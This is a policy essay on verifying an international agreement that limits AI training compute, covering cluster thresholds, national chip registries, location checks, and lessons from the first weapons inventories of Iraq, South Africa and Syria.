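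*The Closing Window* (2026) considers what governments could do if developers learned to train dangerous models across many permitted clusters. Limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters might be enough. If not, governments could lower the size limit, which would require more intrusive tracking. Internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, though a competent adversary might disguise them. Intelligence agencies could also try to find the operations directly.

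Better algorithms weaken a threshold even if nobody splits a cluster to stay below it. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 5 after one year and to less than one after three to keep covering the same capability. A higher starting threshold makes the problem worse. In under four years, 16 H100s could do what 1,000 do today, so a threshold left at 1,000 would then exempt clusters able to do about 60 times as much as the largest it exempts today. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of seven on its own.

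Better chips raise the detection limit, because satellites pick up cooling equipment, and cooling depends on heat rather than computing speed. If performance per watt grows by 1.6 times a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a site that draws 10 MW will hold about 16,000 H100-equivalents next year. By then, better algorithms will have lowered the necessary threshold to about 5 H100-equivalents. The detection limit would go from 625 times the necessary threshold to about 3,000 times in a single year. Both rates are rough, and a ban on AI research, if it worked, would slow the first.

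A treaty that needs an amendment for every adjustment could not keep up with this. Under the draft, the head of the Technical Body could change the size threshold for a covered cluster immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could block it.

### Starting with the largest sites

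States could also begin with a high threshold and lower it as their inspectors gain experience. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues propose that authorities start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the smallest covered clusters within two years. This timetable conflicts with Article V of their draft agreement, which gives states 120 days to register all covered clusters.

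Registering the largest sites first makes sense because they could be used to break the training limits fastest and are the easiest to find. They also hold most of the chips, so inspectors would soon be monitoring the majority of chips even while most clusters were still unregistered.

A state could use the delay to hide chips. Scher and colleagues therefore propose sending personnel to the major data centers on the first day to stop anyone from removing hardware. Owners of all covered clusters would also have to report to their own governments that day. In effect, the threshold for domestic reporting would be 16 from the start, and only the threshold for monitoring would fall in steps.

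### Tonnage tiers for chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has a permanent version of this arrangement. It deals with a similar problem, because many ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a precursor of mustard gas and an ingredient in some inks. The treaty sorts chemicals by danger and sets two annual thresholds for most groups, one for declaring a plant and a higher one for routine inspections.

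| Chemicals | Declare above | Routine inspections above |
|---|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other toxic chemicals on Schedule 2, such as amiton | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Precursors on Schedule 2, such as thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The most dangerous substances, such as sarin, are on Schedule 1, which has much stricter rules. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and only for permitted purposes such as medical research or testing protective equipment.

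An AI agreement could copy the double threshold. States might have to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but inspectors would routinely visit only those above 1,000 and a random sample of the rest. A small laboratory would have to file a form but would rarely be inspected. The agreement could also set a lower threshold for chips connected by fast networks than for those connected by slow ones.

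The convention also prevents plants from escaping declaration by dropping below the threshold at reporting time. A plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals must be declared if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three years or is expected to exceed it in the next. A similar rule for AI would cover any cluster that had been above the threshold at any time since the last declaration, even if its owner had later split it up.

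The tonnage thresholds in the Chemical Weapons Convention still work well. A tonne of thiodiglycol yields about as much mustard gas now as it did when diplomats finished the text in 1992, so nobody has had to lower its threshold to account for better chemistry.

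## National registries that would supply the data

A government can declare only the chips it knows about. Private companies own most of the world's AI chips, and no government is known to keep a full list of the chips on its territory. To make an accurate declaration, a state would first need its companies to report to a national authority, which would check the reports and add them up. Nuclear and chemical arms control already work this way.

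### From company to treaty body

Every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must run a "state system of accounting for and control of nuclear material". The state divides its plants into zones called material balance areas. Plant operators measure the material that enters and leaves each zone and report the amounts to the national authority. The authority sends them to the IAEA in a fixed format with one line for each batch. If a reactor operator ships spent fuel on March 5, the state has until April 30 to report it. About once a year, the operator counts or measures everything in the zone and compares the result with its records.

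In an AI agreement, a zone could be a server hall and a batch could be a delivery of identical chips. The bookkeeping would be easier than for nuclear material because chips can be counted exactly. If a hall should hold 5,000 chips, a count would show whether any were missing. A plant that dissolves tonnes of spent fuel can't measure its plutonium exactly, so the amount stolen in a small theft may be less than the measurement error.

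National nuclear authorities are supposed to catch mistakes before a report goes abroad, but the IAEA has noted that some lack the staff, legal powers or independence to do so. In the European Union, operators report to the European Commission, which has its own nuclear inspectors. Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency in 1991 that sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants.

The United States and China might need a joint agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities in Argentina and Brazil. Each country's own authority would want to catch companies that hide chips from the government, but it may protect a company that does so on the government's behalf.

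The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to designate a National Authority and to make violations a crime under its own law. American chemical companies send their declarations to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that also controls chip exports. BIS checks and compiles them, and the State Department forwards them to the treaty organization in The Hague. In China, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles chemical declarations and also oversees much of the data center industry. Both countries could therefore have the office that already handles chemical declarations collect AI declarations too.

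The treaty organization deals only with governments, so any penalty for a company must come from national law. The US law of 1998 set civil fines of up to $5,000 for each reporting violation, and up to a year in prison for knowing violations. A $5,000 fine would do little to deter the owner of 1,000 H100s, which cost about $31 million at 2025 prices.

Setting up a reporting system also takes time. The first chemical declarations were due in May 1997, 30 days after the convention took effect. Congress passed the implementing law in October 1998, Commerce issued its regulations at the end of 1999, and the American industry data reached The Hague in 2000, about three years late. To meet the 120-day deadline in Scher and colleagues' draft, a state would probably need its domestic reporting law in place before it joined.

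### What the United States collects

In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have made companies report their largest AI clusters and most powerful models every quarter. The rule never took effect, but it is the closest the United States has come to a national register of AI clusters. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) presents the rule as an extension of the bureau's surveys of the defense industry under the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Biden executive order behind the rule had called for companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of each large cluster. Those reports would have covered much of what a declaration needs, though only for the few sites above the order's very high threshold.

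Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order. Any president can revoke a predecessor's executive order, so a treaty would need a reporting duty that Congress has written into law.

Congress is close to passing a law on chip locations, though it would cover only exported chips. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad, so that officials can tell whether someone has diverted them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the measure needed, agreed on December 3 to attach it to the annual defense bill. The final text had not appeared by the next day, but Congress has passed the defense bill every year for more than half a century.

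In June, Representative Huizenga offered a version of the act as an amendment to the House defense bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It would let Commerce keep what amounts to a chip registry, a record of each exported chip's location and current end-user. Commerce could demand the information from anyone who designs, makes, sells, distributes or guards the chips.

However, Commerce would not have to create the record at all. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that Congress should make it compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. The duty to report suspicious chips also became weaker as the bill moved through Congress:

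- The House China Select Committee published an early text under which license holders had to report promptly any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or with the wrong user.
- The version that a House committee passed in March, which Rehman quotes, required Commerce's final rule to include a duty to report chips that fail the check.
- Huizenga's June version says only that the final rule "may include" such a duty.

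Commerce would also have a year to issue its rule, instead of the 180 days in the 2025 bill. If the bill becomes law this month with the one-year deadline, the requirement may not start until December 2027.

Huizenga's text exempts all chips inside the United States, which is a bigger gap for a treaty. American officials might know about a shipment of 5,000 chips in Malaysia but not about 500,000 in Texas, even though a territorial rule would require the United States to declare the Texas chips. The record would be more useful for checking Malaysia's declaration than for preparing an American one.

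Export license records have a similar gap. An application identifies the product, quantity, buyer and intended destination, but the chips may move afterwards, and sales to many allied countries don't require a license. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have extended licensing worldwide, creating records for many more countries. BIS formally repealed most of the rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

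The same November rule fills part of another gap by collecting information on who uses the chips. The law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that since 2009 BIS had not treated renting out computing power as an export, so a Chinese company could rent restricted chips in another country without a license. Under the new rule, exporters need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million points of Total Processing Performance (about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The limit applies to the total across data centers that share their workloads, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing a customer's chips among linked sites.

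One license condition gives BIS a minimum figure for US sales of certain AI chips. According to the Federal Register (2026), a company that exports these chips to China must certify that it ships no more than half as many there as it sells for use in the United States. If a company licensed to export 200,000 chips of one model complies, it must have sold at least 400,000 of them to American users. The condition does not give BIS the addresses where those chips went.

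Senator Mark Warner's Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, introduced in July 2026, would cover domestic sites but count electricity rather than chips. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), every data center with a demand of at least 25 MW would have to report its electricity contracted or used, any on-site generation, backup capacity and average power usage effectiveness to the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency. Power usage effectiveness is a site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers. If a site draws 100 MW and has a ratio of 1.25, 80 MW reaches the computers.

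The two agencies would publish the data every year, so foreign analysts could use it too. Fines would be up to $50,000 a day for negligent failures to report and up to $100,000 a day for knowing ones, and companies could not use confidentiality agreements to avoid disclosure. But the draft doesn't name the federal agency that would collect the fines in states that choose not to enforce the law. King & Spalding considers the bill unlikely to pass in its current form this session of Congress.

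Another part of the bill shows how hard it can be to distinguish AI sites from other data centers. It would deny a tax break to most "AI data centers" that lack a green-building certificate. The bill defines an AI data center as a site with at least one graphics processor where AI accounts for at least 20 percent of use, but it doesn't specify whether to measure use by floor space, electricity or computing time. A company could therefore choose whichever measure kept its site below the threshold. A treaty that counted AI chips instead of classifying sites would avoid this problem.

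Existing U.S. energy surveys add little. The government's regular survey of commercial buildings covers only a sample, and a confidentiality law lets officials use individual answers only for statistics. In early 2024 the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, used an emergency procedure to order cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. A mining company and an industry group sued, and within weeks the agency agreed to stop the survey and destroy the answers it had received. Owners of AI data centers can spend more on lawsuits than cryptocurrency miners can, which is another reason to base reporting on a clear law.

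### Europe and China

The European Union's energy efficiency rules already require operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report each year to a European database. They report the site's owner, operator and location, its installed power, its energy and water use, and a general rating of its server capacity, but not the number or model of its AI chips. The rules exempt sites that serve only defense or civil protection, and the public sees only totals for each country and for the Union.

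This database would have most of what a declaration needs if the Union added chip counts, serial numbers and defense sites. The Union's newer plans have focused on building data centers rather than counting them. The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission announced in April 2025, was meant to at least triple data center capacity in five to seven years. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and to document the computing power used. These records show how much computing went into a model, but not what hardware a country has.

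China publishes national totals. In mid-2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put the country's AI computing capacity at 788 billion billion operations per second. If those are 16-bit operations, as is usual in Chinese statistics on AI computing, that is the capacity of about 800,000 H100 chips. Other countries cannot check a single national total site by site.

Chinese officials must know much more than they publish. Under rules from 2023, a project that expects to use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average load of about 570 kW, has to pass an energy review before construction. Companies that rent out data center space also need a telecommunications license. In May 2025, the ministry announced a plan to connect public computing centers across the country and give their resources standard identifiers, so that customers can find spare capacity. This catalog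 could later supply data for a declaration, but it would leave out companies' private clusters and military ones.

The table converts the thresholds to H100-equivalents, at 1 kW per chip where the rule counts electricity.

| Source of data | Status | Smallest amount covered, in H100-equivalents | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal of 2024 | Never took effect | About 100,000 | Nearly all clusters |
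| Chip Security Act record | Optional for Commerce in the June text | A single exported chip | Chips in the United States |
| BIS rule of November 2026 | In force | About 760, provided to companies from China and certain other countries | Chips that serve anyone else |
| Warner's data center bill | Unlikely to pass this session | About 25,000 | Number and type of chips |
| EU energy database | In force | About 500 | Number and type of chips |
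| Chinese energy reviews | In force | About 570 | Number and type of chips, as far as is known |

The European and Chinese thresholds are low enough to be useful, although both are more than 30 times the 16-chip threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft. The American measures come closer to counting chips, but none that is in force or likely to pass covers the chips in American data centers.

### A chip registry, step by step

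A registry built for a treaty could track each chip from manufacture to disposal. Most proposals have a government office run it, but an independent international nonprofit could run it instead.

The manufacturer would make the first entry by giving each chip an identifier and sending it to the registry with the chip's specifications. Most manufacturers already put serial numbers on their chips, but a printed number is easy to remove or copy. A better identifier would be a secret cryptographic key stored inside the chip, which the chip could use to prove its identity to a remote computer without revealing the key. Separate security chips that can do this cost less than a dollar, but a smuggler could swap them, so the designer of a processor worth $40,000 or more would have to build the function into the processor itself. A new registry could start with ordinary serial numbers and add better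 identifiers later.

When the manufacturer sells a chip, both the manufacturer and the buyer would report the sale, perhaps within a week. Later sales would be reported the same way. The buyer's confirmation matters most because, without it, a company could keep 1,000 chips for a secret cluster and report that it had sold them to someone else. The registry would verify each company's identity and ultimate owner when the company opened an account. Cloud providers could report long-term rentals automatically.

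Some powerful graphics chips end up in gaming computers, and tracking them there would invade people's privacy for little benefit. The registry could stop tracking a chip once a low-risk owner had bought it, but keep the shop's order number. Large retailers would need audits because they could hide chips by reporting false sales to thousands of gamers. A company that later bought such chips in bulk would have to register them again.

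Owners would report when a chip is scrapped, lost or stolen. Most owners sell their old chips when they upgrade, so a company that reported thousands as scrapped would deserve a closer look.

A deposit could encourage owners to keep their entries current. The manufacturer might pay 5 percent of the chip's price, and the registry would return it in five yearly installments to whoever owned the chip. The owner of a $40,000 chip would get $400 a year, which is probably too little to stop a smuggler who can resell the chip at a high markup. But an unclaimed deposit would show the registry which chip to look for and who last owned it.

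A registry like this would work best for new chips. States would need other means to find the millions of chips already in use. An American registry would also not cover the AI chips that Huawei and other Chinese companies make for their home market, so China would need its own registry.

### Location checks as a source of entries

Owners may forget to report that they have moved a chip, or lie about it. An automatic check could update the registry or show that an entry is wrong. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, compares several ways of checking. It favors a central system of signal-delay checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads. CSET found this combination more robust than inventory software, video inspections or asking owners to mail in chips, and cheaper than relying on physical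 inspections alone.

CSET recommends that one organization, such as BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, know where every chip is supposed to be and check that it is there, even after the chip has changed hands several times. That organization would in effect have to keep a registry, because it would need a record of each chip's intended location to tell whether the chip was in the wrong place.

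The Chip Security Act would accept much weaker data. Under Huizenga's text, the mechanism could be a location signal, a periodic audit or, in some cases, a company's statement that all its chips are accounted for. Such a statement might satisfy an export official without giving a registry any addresses.

CSET estimates that a location signal is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). In northern Virginia, a circle with that radius contains well over a hundred data centers. The signal could confirm the region listed in a registry entry, but inspectors would still have to confirm the building.

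Nvidia already gathers some of this information. On November 30, it said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software uses server data and signal delays to check whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). It covers more than 100,000 chips so far, or about 0.5 percent of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's worldwide count.

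Nvidia asks neoclouds for lists of their customers and each customer's needs before it allocates chips, according to a report in The Information cited in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). A national authority could therefore get much of its first data from a few chip designers instead of thousands of chip owners. It would still need reports from the owners to check the designers' figures.

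### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

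Foster's account is secondhand, but Nvidia's announcement two and a half weeks later supports it, since a company is unlikely to impose software on its customers that it believes cannot work. The announcement doesn't prove that the software would stop a determined smuggler, and CSET warns that location checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. But the technology can be less reliable for a registry than for export enforcement, because most owners have no reason to hide their chips. If 98 percent of chips report normally, investigators can focus on the rest.

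Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to have an operating license, verified before they could connect. Owners would have a strong reason to register, since an unlicensed chip would be much less useful. But a system that can block chips from connecting would also attract hackers, and foreign buyers may not want to depend on American permission.

Cost is a weaker objection to a registry than to location tracking. CSET expects tracking to have a "feasible but non-trivial cost", while a basic registry needs only a serial number and a few forms for each chip. Registration would be harder for small laboratories than for cloud companies, which already track their equipment, but a university with 24 chips could file a one-page form once a year.

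Companies have good reason to worry that a registry would reveal trade secrets. A list of chips by owner, site and tenant would show competitors who is preparing a large training run and which cloud provider has won the contract. Chemical companies raised similar concerns, and the US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention exempts their confidential business information from public records requests. An AI agreement could include a similar exemption. The treaty body needs the number and type of chips at each site, but the national authority could keep the most sensitive entries, the tenants' names, and release them only during an investigation.

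Some supporters of a registry would instead publish everything, as the IAEA does with the locations of power reactors. Publication would let journalists and researchers look for errors, but companies try to keep their chip orders secret, which was never true of reactor locations. I expect far more companies would cooperate with a confidential registry.

The last objection, raised in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, is that hackers who found a flaw in the tracking system could locate chips in sensitive military and government computers, or even disable them. Huizenga's text partly addresses this, since it does not direct Commerce to require remote shutdown switches or hardware changes, and it exempts chips in the United States. But manufacturers sell the same models at home and abroad, so a flaw in an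 exported chip may also exist in one at a US military base.

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, contained tracking or remote shutdown functions. Nvidia denied that it did. Beijing is unlikely to let an American company or agency collect location signals from inside Chinese data centers, even if the treaty requires it. A registry of serial numbers that China keeps itself and inspectors check in person would avoid this problem, though inspectors would take longer to find out that a chip had moved.

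Smuggled chips would still be hard to register. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3 that computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China. A Chinese company that owns smuggled chips would be reluctant to report their serial numbers, because American officials could use them to trace and punish its suppliers. The United States may have to choose between punishing past smuggling and getting a complete list. A treaty could offer an amnesty for chips that states declare by a set date, and bar the parties from using declarations to enforce export controls.

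## The first inventory and what past first inventories left out

The baseline has to include the millions of chips already in use, because later declarations report only changes and can't correct an omission. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the parties track every new chip from the factory, they have to search for hidden chips only once, when a state joins.

### The balance

Verifiers can test a baseline before visiting any site by working out how many chips a country should have:

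produced or imported − exported − destroyed − declared = unaccounted for

Suppose sales records show 2 million AI chips entering a country that makes none. Its government shows that companies sold 150,000 of them abroad and scrapped 50,000, and it declares 1.7 million. That leaves 100,000 chips unaccounted for.

This remainder is a small difference between large numbers, so modest errors in them can change it greatly. If the import figure could be wrong by 3 percent in either direction, the true remainder could be anywhere between 40,000 and 160,000. A state can also make the remainder look smaller by overstating how many chips it destroyed. Verifiers should therefore ask for proof of destruction, such as the remains of the chips or a scrap dealer's list of their serial numbers.

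Worldwide, imports and exports cancel out. A chip smuggled from Malaysia to China upsets both countries' balances but leaves the global one unchanged. But a global balance works only if nearly every state takes part, because chips in a country that declares nothing look the same as hidden ones.

### Iraq

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly checked the fuel of its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Iraqi scientists were using other buildings at Tuwaitha, and secret plants elsewhere, to learn how to enrich uranium for a bomb. The inspectors visited only what Iraq had declared, and they found nothing wrong there.

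In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave it 15 days to list its long-range missiles and its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons materials. Iraq denied having a nuclear or biological weapons program. In late June, acting on intelligence that included a defector's account, inspectors photographed trucks carrying uranium enrichment equipment away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. Iraq admitted to the enrichment program on July 7. The Council then demanded a "full, final and complete disclosure". Over the following years, Iraq submitted a series of declarations under that name and revised them as inspectors found gaps.

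The balance worked best for missiles, because the Soviet Union had sold them and knew the number.

| Scud missiles | Number |
|---|---|
| Imported from the Soviet Union | 819 |
| Fired in training, tests and two wars | 686 |
| Destroyed under UN supervision in July 1991 | 48 |
| Remainder | 85 |

Iraq declared about 50 missiles in April 1991. In March 1992 it admitted that it had held back more than 80 others, which it said it had secretly destroyed. UN inspectors eventually identified the remains of 83.

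Inspectors uncovered Iraq's biological program through a similar calculation. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient laboratories use to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. In April 1995 the inspectors reported that they could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July Iraq admitted producing anthrax and botulinum toxin but denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over crates of documents it said it had found on his chicken farm, and conceded that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

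Inspectors were never able to account for the rest of Iraq's weapons. Iraq had destroyed many of them in 1991 without supervision and with few records, so it could not show what had happened to them. Its last declaration, in December 2002, ran to about 12,000 pages and resolved little. The United States and its allies invaded three months later. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country, found no stockpiles, and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Much of what inspectors had listed as unaccounted for had been destroyed without adequate records.

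### South Africa

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material as of September 30. It did not mention that it had built six nuclear bombs and taken them apart. The treaty required it to declare all its nuclear material, but not to describe past weapons work. According to an account published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, the South Africans melted the bomb material, some hundreds of kilograms of enriched uranium, into ingots, put it in a safe and presented it as part of the opening inventory.

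Inspectors could weigh the ingots. It was much harder to establish that South Africa's enrichment plants had not produced more. They used a balance for this too, based on the fact that an enrichment plant concentrates uranium-235, the type needed for bombs, but doesn't create any:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste

One hundred tonnes of natural uranium contains about 711 kg of uranium-235. If the enrichment waste holds 400 kg of that, the product should hold 311 kg. A 5 percent error in measuring the waste would change the product estimate by 20 kg, and the IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb.

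South Africa first offered the operating records of its closed pilot enrichment plant, which the IAEA team welcomed but did not consider sufficient. South Africa also supplied a report on the completeness of its inventory, including a history of production, transfers and imports, and let the team into every place it asked to see, including closed facilities. The uranium-235 balances for both the pilot plant and a larger one still showed apparent discrepancies. Members of the IAEA team went back four times, questioned the operators and reworked the plant's historical records in detail. According to PNNL's account, they could do this only because the South Africans "hadn't followed the rules" and had kept 15 years of operating records.

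In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed South Africa's bomb program and invited the IAEA to examine what remained. The government said it had already destroyed the weapon components, drawings and software, according to *South Africa* (2023), an archived briefing on the inspectors' visit. Losing the drawings mattered little for the inventory because the production records survived. By September the IAEA had concluded that the pilot plant's output was consistent with the declared stock, within the uncertainty of the data.

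Full clearance took much longer. Abdul Samad Minty, South Africa's governor on the IAEA board, said the agency needed nearly 18 years to conclude that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Some of that delay had nothing to do with South Africa, because the IAEA began to draw this broader conclusion only after the reforms that followed the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program.

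### Syria

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks. On October 23 it submitted its initial declaration to the treaty body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), listing 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By January 2016 inspectors had verified the destruction of all the declared chemical weapons. In April 2017 Syrian government forces attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin.

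The OPCW set up a team in April 2014 to check Syria's chemical weapons declaration, and the team's questions led Syria to amend it 17 times by 2023, according to OPCW's *Accession of the Syrian Arab Republic to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023). The amendments added a production facility, four research facilities, work on five more chemical agents and several thousand munitions. An expert quoted in Arms Control Today's *Syria Declares More Chemical Facilities* said the added production facility was for ricin, a poison made from castor beans.

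When the team asked for original documents, Syria often replied that they did not exist or that it could not obtain them. From April 2021, Syria refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert. In 2023, the OPCW still could not verify what had happened to several hundred tonnes of agents and precursors and several thousand large munitions.

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let inspectors back in. In January 2026 they handed over 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages of documents (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026). The old government had declared 26 locations. Inspectors now have information that over 100 more may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme, and by May they had visited just over 20 (OPCW, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, 2026).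 That month inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. In June Syria amended its declaration again, adding a production facility, two storage facilities, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents (Hammoud, *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*, 2026).

Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August, and Syria announced the destruction of a first missile on November 26 (Shatta 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*). The declaration remains unfinished. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubts that it will ever be completely accurate (Flatoff 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). He blamed Israeli airstrikes and the regional war for part of the difficulty.

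Evidence can disappear quickly even when a government is cooperating, as happened in Syria. In August 2025 chemical weapons experts from the Assad era told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Inspectors asked the new authorities to keep the cylinders where they were, but poor security delayed the visit until late January. When the team arrived, Syrian officials said the cylinders were gone. The next day they said that someone had removed them on December 24 and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard, inspectors saw parts that may have come from the cylinders. The OPCW can't say with confidence how many cylinders there were or what they contained.

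### Why South Africa's account closed

South Africa's government wanted inspectors to believe it, its engineers were there to answer questions, and its plant records went back 15 years. Syria has had a cooperative government for two years and some of Assad's experts have talked, but most of the questions are still unresolved. It mainly lacks reliable records. Similarly, Iraq had no stockpile left to declare by 2002 but couldn't prove it, partly because years of lying had ruined its credibility and partly because nobody had kept a proper log of the destruction in 1991.

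These three cases suggest that records should come first, because nobody can write a trustworthy destruction log ten years late. A government can decide to cooperate at any time, and inspectors can look for retired staff. Three cases are not many, though, and South Africa's was the easiest, since nearly all its bomb material came from one plant.

An AI agreement could therefore start by having each state require chip makers, distributors, cloud companies and scrap dealers to keep their records of purchases, sales, repairs and disposals, long before the first declaration is due. This would cost little, since companies already list expensive servers in their accounts. A second rule, based on the case of the Syrian cylinders, could require inspectors to photograph and seal newly disclosed chips within days, even if a full count has to wait.

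### Counting the world's chips

The best public estimates leave much for a first inventory to establish. Epoch AI could not trace owners for 4.5 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips it counted, and it found the sites of only about 15 percent. These figures date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and the total has almost certainly grown since.

The 4.5 million chips include 1.12 million that Epoch attributed to China without tying them to particular companies. The other 3.36 million or so belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Further tracing could reduce the number of unexplained chips to the roughly one million that Koopmanschap and Barten estimate, or 5 percent of the overall total.

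Even a much better inventory would miss a lot of computing power. A 1 percent error would be about 202,000 chips. Half that many chips would perform 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours if each matched an H100 and ran at 40 percent of its rated speed.

How much error the parties can accept depends on the limit they want to enforce. Scher and colleagues propose a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which 80 hidden H100s would pass in a year at the same 40 percent utilization. That is one chip in 250,000 of the world total, and no inventory will ever be that complete. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would set the ceiling at 10^27 FLOP, which would take 80,000 H100s a year to reach, or 0.4 percent of the world total. An inventory might conceivably be that complete, at least for new chips with good sales records. Under the lower ceiling, the parties would have to keep looking for small hidden clusters however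 good the first count was.

Under Scher and colleagues' plan, intelligence agencies and police forces from the member countries would search together for existing chips, using mandatory reports, supply records, power data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

### Easier than plutonium, and harder

Serial numbers are the biggest advantage chips have over nuclear material. South Africa's uranium balance could show that some kilograms seemed to be missing, but not which kilograms or who had last held them. If manufacturers hand over the serial number and first buyer of every chip they have sold, verifiers can remove the declared chips from that list and see which chips are undeclared and who first bought each one.

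The first term in the balance is also easier to establish. Because so few companies design or manufacture AI chips, verifiers can compare the designers' sales with the factories' output. The Soviet sales figure provided this term for Iraq's missiles. The check would be weaker for chips that China makes for its own market, since Chinese companies would hold both the sales and the production records.

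Chips also wear out or become uneconomical to run within several years, while plutonium lasts for millennia. But a hidden stock of chips can still become more capable as algorithms improve. If half the stock failed within three years and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the surviving half could do about 13 times as much as the whole stock could at the start.

Another difference makes cheating easier with chips than with plutonium. Making plutonium leaves chemical traces, which the IAEA used in 1992 to challenge North Korea's first declaration, but inspectors would find no such residue on a chip that had trained a forbidden model.

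Each resale makes a chip harder to trace from its manufacturer. If 95 percent of sellers could identify their buyer, verifiers could trace only about 86 percent of chips to their present owner after three sales. Smuggled chips are even harder to trace, because the first recorded buyer may be a shell company that no longer exists, and everyone who handled the chip afterward has a reason to lie.

The timing of the count matters because the stock of chips is growing. If factories ship 10 million chips a year, they ship about 190,000 every week, nearly 1 percent of Epoch's total. Two states that count a week apart could both miss a large shipment, or both include it. All parties should therefore declare what they held on a single agreed date, much as South Africa declared what it held on September 30, and list chips in transit separately.

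### Room for corrections

Even an honest government will make mistakes in its first declaration, because it will depend on reports from thousands of companies. Some will miscount, misunderstand the definition of a cluster or later find chips they had forgotten in a warehouse. If every correction counts as a violation, an official who discovers 3,000 extra chips has a good reason not to report them.

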